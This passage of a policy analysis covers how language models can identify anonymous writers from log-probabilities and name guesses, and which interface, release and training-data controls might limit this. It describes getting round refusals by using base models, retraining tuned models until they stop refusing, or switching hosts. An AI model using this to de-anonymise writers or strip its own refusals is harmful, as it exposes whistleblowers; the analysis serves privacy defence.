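The right settings depend on who uses the interface. People in a consumer chat app rarely need scores, so withholding them does them little harm. Developers need some measure of the model's confidence in short replies, while researchers need exact values. The recommendations below assume that an audit has found that the model's scores identify authors. They don't include adding noise to the scores, because the amount needed to protect long texts would make the scores useless for most other purposes.

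| Control | Consumer chat | General developer interface | Research interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-token logprobs | Withhold | Withhold, including totals and averages | Return exact values to approved users, or only summary results where those are enough |
| Output-token logprobs | Withhold | Return for likely tokens, with up to five alternatives, but not when the model refuses | Return exact values |
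| Logit bias | Don't offer | Keep it from changing reported values, and hide the values of unlikely tokens | Allow where the study needs it |
| Rounding or noise | Unnecessary | Don't rely on it | Avoid, because it distorts measurements |
| Quota | Ordinary message limits | Daily limit for the whole organization on requests with logprobs | Limit agreed for each project |
| Continuing a user's text | Help with drafts, but no prefilling | Help with drafts, but no prefilling | Allow |
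| Monitoring | Repeated requests to identify authors | One text sent with many writing samples, with stored fingerprints soon deleted | Full logs that an outside reviewer checks |
| Main remaining risk | Someone persuades the model to name a writer | Someone samples many replies to compare names | An approved user or the provider's own staff misuse the scores |

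## What remains when model weights are public

Interface controls work because users reach the model through the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware, where the software computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Nobody else can hide those probabilities, add noise to them or count the requests.

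The person running the model also chooses the version. Many developers publish the base model, which has no refusal training, alongside the instruction-tuned one. If only the tuned version is public, that person can still score texts with it or train it further until it stops refusing. They can also read the numbers the model computes between its input and output, which chat interfaces don't return.

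### Getting scores from an open model

vLLM, a common open-source program for running language models, has a setting that returns the logprob of each input token, according to the forum thread *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* The answer there seems to come from an automated documentation assistant, but one test request is enough to confirm it. vLLM can also accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Completions interface, which vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* covers.

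The hardware needed to run smaller models is affordable. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and usually needs several data-center chips, which people can rent by the hour.

Some companies also host the models. The reference page for Fireworks AI's Completions interface describes the same "echo" setting that OpenAI once combined with logprobs. It also describes a setting that returns only the last part of the prompt, and recommends it for getting the logprobs of a prompt's ending without transferring too much data. Text scoring needs those logprobs because the disputed text comes last. The manager could therefore score the complaint without owning suitable hardware. Fireworks also offers logit biases from −100 to 100, temperatures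 up to 2, and by default up to five alternatives per position.

Other hosts of the same models may return less log-probability data, so an auditor has to test each one. But withholding input-token logprobs protects writers only from people who won't switch to another host or rent a machine and install vLLM.

### What a closed provider's restriction adds

A closed provider's restriction protects a writer only to the extent that its model's scores reveal more than an open model's. For text scoring, the difference is probably small. The experiments by Hu and colleagues and in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* all used open models to score texts, and models with 8 to 70 billion parameters already did well. The model gets most of the information it needs about the candidates from the writing samples. If an open model picked the right employee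 80 percent of the time and a closed model would have done so 90 percent of the time, the restriction would protect one writer in ten.

Name scoring depends on what the model has learned about particular people, and closed models seem to have a large lead in this. Desai and colleagues tested four closed models and one open-weight model on the ICML reviews. Fable 5.2 named the right author for more than half of the reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the weakest closed model, did so for 22 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open-weight model, was right for 5 percent. Across all the human-written texts, it also named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in 5.1 percent of its answers, compared with 0.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

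These are written answers, not log-probabilities, and the closed models gave them to anyone who asked. Withholding the log-probabilities of names therefore adds almost no protection unless the model also refuses to identify authors, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 rarely refuse.

Results from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may also understate the knowledge in open models. In a separate test of whether a human or an AI had written a text's prose, it scored 71 percent, while another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83. Desai and colleagues also measured how often models were right about both the prose and the ideas behind it. GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025, was right 59 percent of the time. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 63 percent and Fable 5.2 had reached 91. If knowledge of individual writers spreads to open models at a similar pace, a closed provider's restriction on name scores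 may protect writers for about a year.

Open models do better when someone gives them a short list of names. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave two open-weight models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training data ended, along with five possible authors for each. When the four wrong names were experts in the same field, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right one first for 42 percent of papers and Llama 3 70B for 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With a stricter method of choosing experts on the same subject, Llama's accuracy fell to 37 percent. When the wrong names came from unrelated fields, Qwen's rose to 69 percent, so the models were relying heavily on subject matter.

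The models Gloire and Mitra tested did roughly twice as well as chance. Gloire and Mitra emphasize that the models did nearly four times as well as people, but chance is the safer comparison. The 20 graduate researchers they recruited were right only 11 percent of the time, well below chance, so something about the lists may have misled the researchers.

Combining the two models' rankings didn't improve accuracy, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Gloire and Mitra infer that restricting access to particular models wouldn't easily remove the risk. That seems right for a manager with a short list of possible authors, but it is less convincing for someone with no list, who depends on the model to come up with the name.

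### The missing comparison

No study from 2026 appears to have scored the same texts with an open base model, its tuned version and a leading closed model. *GerAV* (2026) compares how well open and closed models judge whether two German texts share an author, but it first fine-tunes the open models for the task. Larger models generally did better. The results show what a determined person could build, but not how much the models' original scores reveal about authorship.

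*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) provides better evidence on base and tuned versions, though it concerns their internal states. It turned each text into an embedding by averaging a model's final internal states, then searched about 21,800 texts for ones by the same author. The five closest matches included a text by the right author in 25.3 percent of searches with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 24.7 percent with the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning had barely affected the information about authors, although these models had presumably not had training aimed at attribution requests.

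*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) came closer to testing such training. Laubrock asked six open base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, even in models whose answers did not. Tuning made the answers worse on average. In a further experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. This improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them for chat messages. The probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A small amount of training had changed the model's answers without removing the information behind them, and the worry is that refusal training would do the same. But telling human from AI text is much simpler than telling individual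 writers apart, so the same experiment with named writers could turn out differently.

An informal test provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written an unpublished post, and two were right. A commenter then gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the post followed by the word "Author:", and it produced the blogger's name with several extra i's. The blogger had once used that spelling in a subscription form, so the model may have been reproducing the layout of old posts. Nobody tried the tuned version of the same model.

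A proper test would run the same text-scoring and name-scoring trials on an open base model, its tuned version, a copy trained to refuse attribution requests, and a leading closed model. The closed provider would run its own trials and report only where the true author ranked. The tester would then subtract the best open model's accuracy from the closed model's, separately for well-known and little-known writers, to measure how much protection the closed provider's restriction gives. *Truesight*, a proposal for a similar benchmark, suggests reading the log-probabilities of a fixed set of options when a model won't answer, which would let the tester compare models that refuse with models that don't.

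### Decisions before release

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to test them for authorship attribution before release. If the test finds a problem, publishing only the tuned version would protect writers very little, because the text scores of tuned models are only somewhat less accurate than those of base models, and other developers' base models are already public.

Research would lose much more if developers stopped publishing base models. Laubrock needed the base versions to find out what tuning had changed. For two models, he also used copies saved after each stage of training, and found that the change happened while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues. Sorensen and colleagues needed base models to show that instruction tuning had damaged the ability to adapt to a user. Without base models, outsiders would struggle to check whether a refusal safeguard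 had removed anything.

Filtering the training data looks more promising against name scoring. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 79 percent of comments in Reddit's C++ forum and 50 percent in its forum on programming languages, but only 13 percent in a forum on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because these help with coding. A developer could keep those posts but delete the usernames. The model could still learn to program from them, but would have less chance to learn how each user writes.

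Some links would survive, because people sign their posts and address each other by name. A developer would also find it hard to predict how many mentions to remove. Desai and colleagues counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public training dataset. This count had a correlation of only 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognized that person's reviews. A developer could measure the effect directly by training two small models on the same posts, one with usernames and one without, and comparing their name scores.

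Removing names from all the training data would do too much harm, because a model that couldn't connect writers with their work would be less useful to literary scholars and worse at tracing a quotation to its source. Filtering only pseudonymous forums, and leaving books and signed journalism alone, would avoid most of this loss. But like unlearning, it would do little to prevent identification by text scoring.

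A developer could instead keep the weights private and offer the model through an interface. That would make access controls possible again but would end outside work on the model's internal states, such as Laubrock's.

### Changing style by hand

Writers can't control which models other people run, but they can change how they write. In 2012, Brennan and colleagues reported that ordinary people could disguise their style well enough to defeat attribution software. But the study had no control group, and it gave people different topics depending on the kind of disguise.

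In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants, whose writing they had collected in 2019. The 65 people whose work they used each supplied at least about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, then wrote an essay of about 500 words describing their neighborhood. The researchers randomly assigned them to write the essay normally, disguise their style however they liked, or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. They also used Google Translate to translate the normal essays into other languages and back into English. They then tried to pick each essay's author from ten candidates, using a standard classifier with 552 features, such as function words and short strings of letters.

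| What happened to the essay | Writers | Right author picked |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 21 | 36.6% |
| Disguised freely | 27 | 14.0% |
| Written in imitation of McCarthy | 17 | 21.5% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 21 | 23.6% |
| Translated into German and back | 21 | 26.5% |
| Translated into German, then Japanese, and back | 21 | 28.9% |

Free disguise removed most of the classifier's advantage over guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time. With 20 candidates, free disguise lowered accuracy to 4.3 percent, slightly below the 5 percent expected from guessing.

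The control group shows why the original study overstated the benefit of disguise. Brennan and colleagues compared disguised essays with each person's earlier writing, on which the classifier was right about 82 percent of the time even with 40 candidates. But one person's earlier texts often share a subject, which can help identify them. When everyone wrote about their neighborhood without disguising their style, accuracy was only 37 percent with ten candidates. Writers may therefore become much harder to identify by avoiding their familiar subjects, even if they don't change their style, but someone reporting misconduct at work usually can't avoid them.

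Wang, Juola and Riddell report that every method lowered accuracy significantly, with p-values below 0.001. Those tests make the results look more certain than they are, because the researchers drew 1,000 sets of candidates from the same few people. In the imitation group, each writer accounts for about 6 percent of the essays. The ranking of the methods is especially doubtful, since imitation had worked better than free disguise in the original study.

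### Changing style by machine

Translation takes less effort than disguise but is less reliable. It copied the misspelling "optomistic", which could identify someone who often makes that mistake. It also turned a "drywall and T-bar installator" into "drywall and T-bar information". Using an online translation service also gives its operator a copy of the draft, and Wang, Juola and Riddell warn that a whistleblower would need a tool that works offline.

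Language models paraphrase more fluently, but the protection varies greatly. In tests by Desai and colleagues, paraphrasing protected private peer reviews much better than other texts. Opus 5.5's accuracy in identifying authors fell only from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments and from 35 to 31 percent on research papers. Famous writers gained the least. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 after.

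With an open-weight model, writers can disguise their style without sending the draft to anyone. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes a model, run on the researchers' own hardware, that adopts a random persona and rewrites the text in that persona's voice. The model often began with the persona's life story, which a writer would have to delete. Detectors may also flag the result as written by AI, which an employer could use as an excuse to dismiss a genuine complaint.

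None of these tests used likelihood scoring. Wang, Juola and Riddell used the classifier described above, another based only on function words, and a small neural network trained to recognize the candidates. Desai and colleagues asked models for a name. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tests a rewriting system called KiP against a program that compares embeddings and against authorship verification. A disguise that defeats these methods may still leave small traces of the author's preferences, which add up when a large model scores a long text.

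The essays that Wang, Juola and Riddell collected would suit a first test well. They all cover the same subject, each comes with earlier writing by the same person, and the control group provides a baseline for accuracy without disguise. A researcher could score every essay with an open base model and see whether free disguise still brings accuracy close to chance.

Writers with a suitable computer can run a smaller version of this test offline. They can score a draft with a sample of their own writing placed before it, then with samples by several other people on similar subjects. If their own sample gives the highest score, the draft needs more work. Even if it doesn't, a larger model or a better sample might still identify them. Imitating a colleague is a bad way to lower the score because it could direct suspicion at that person.
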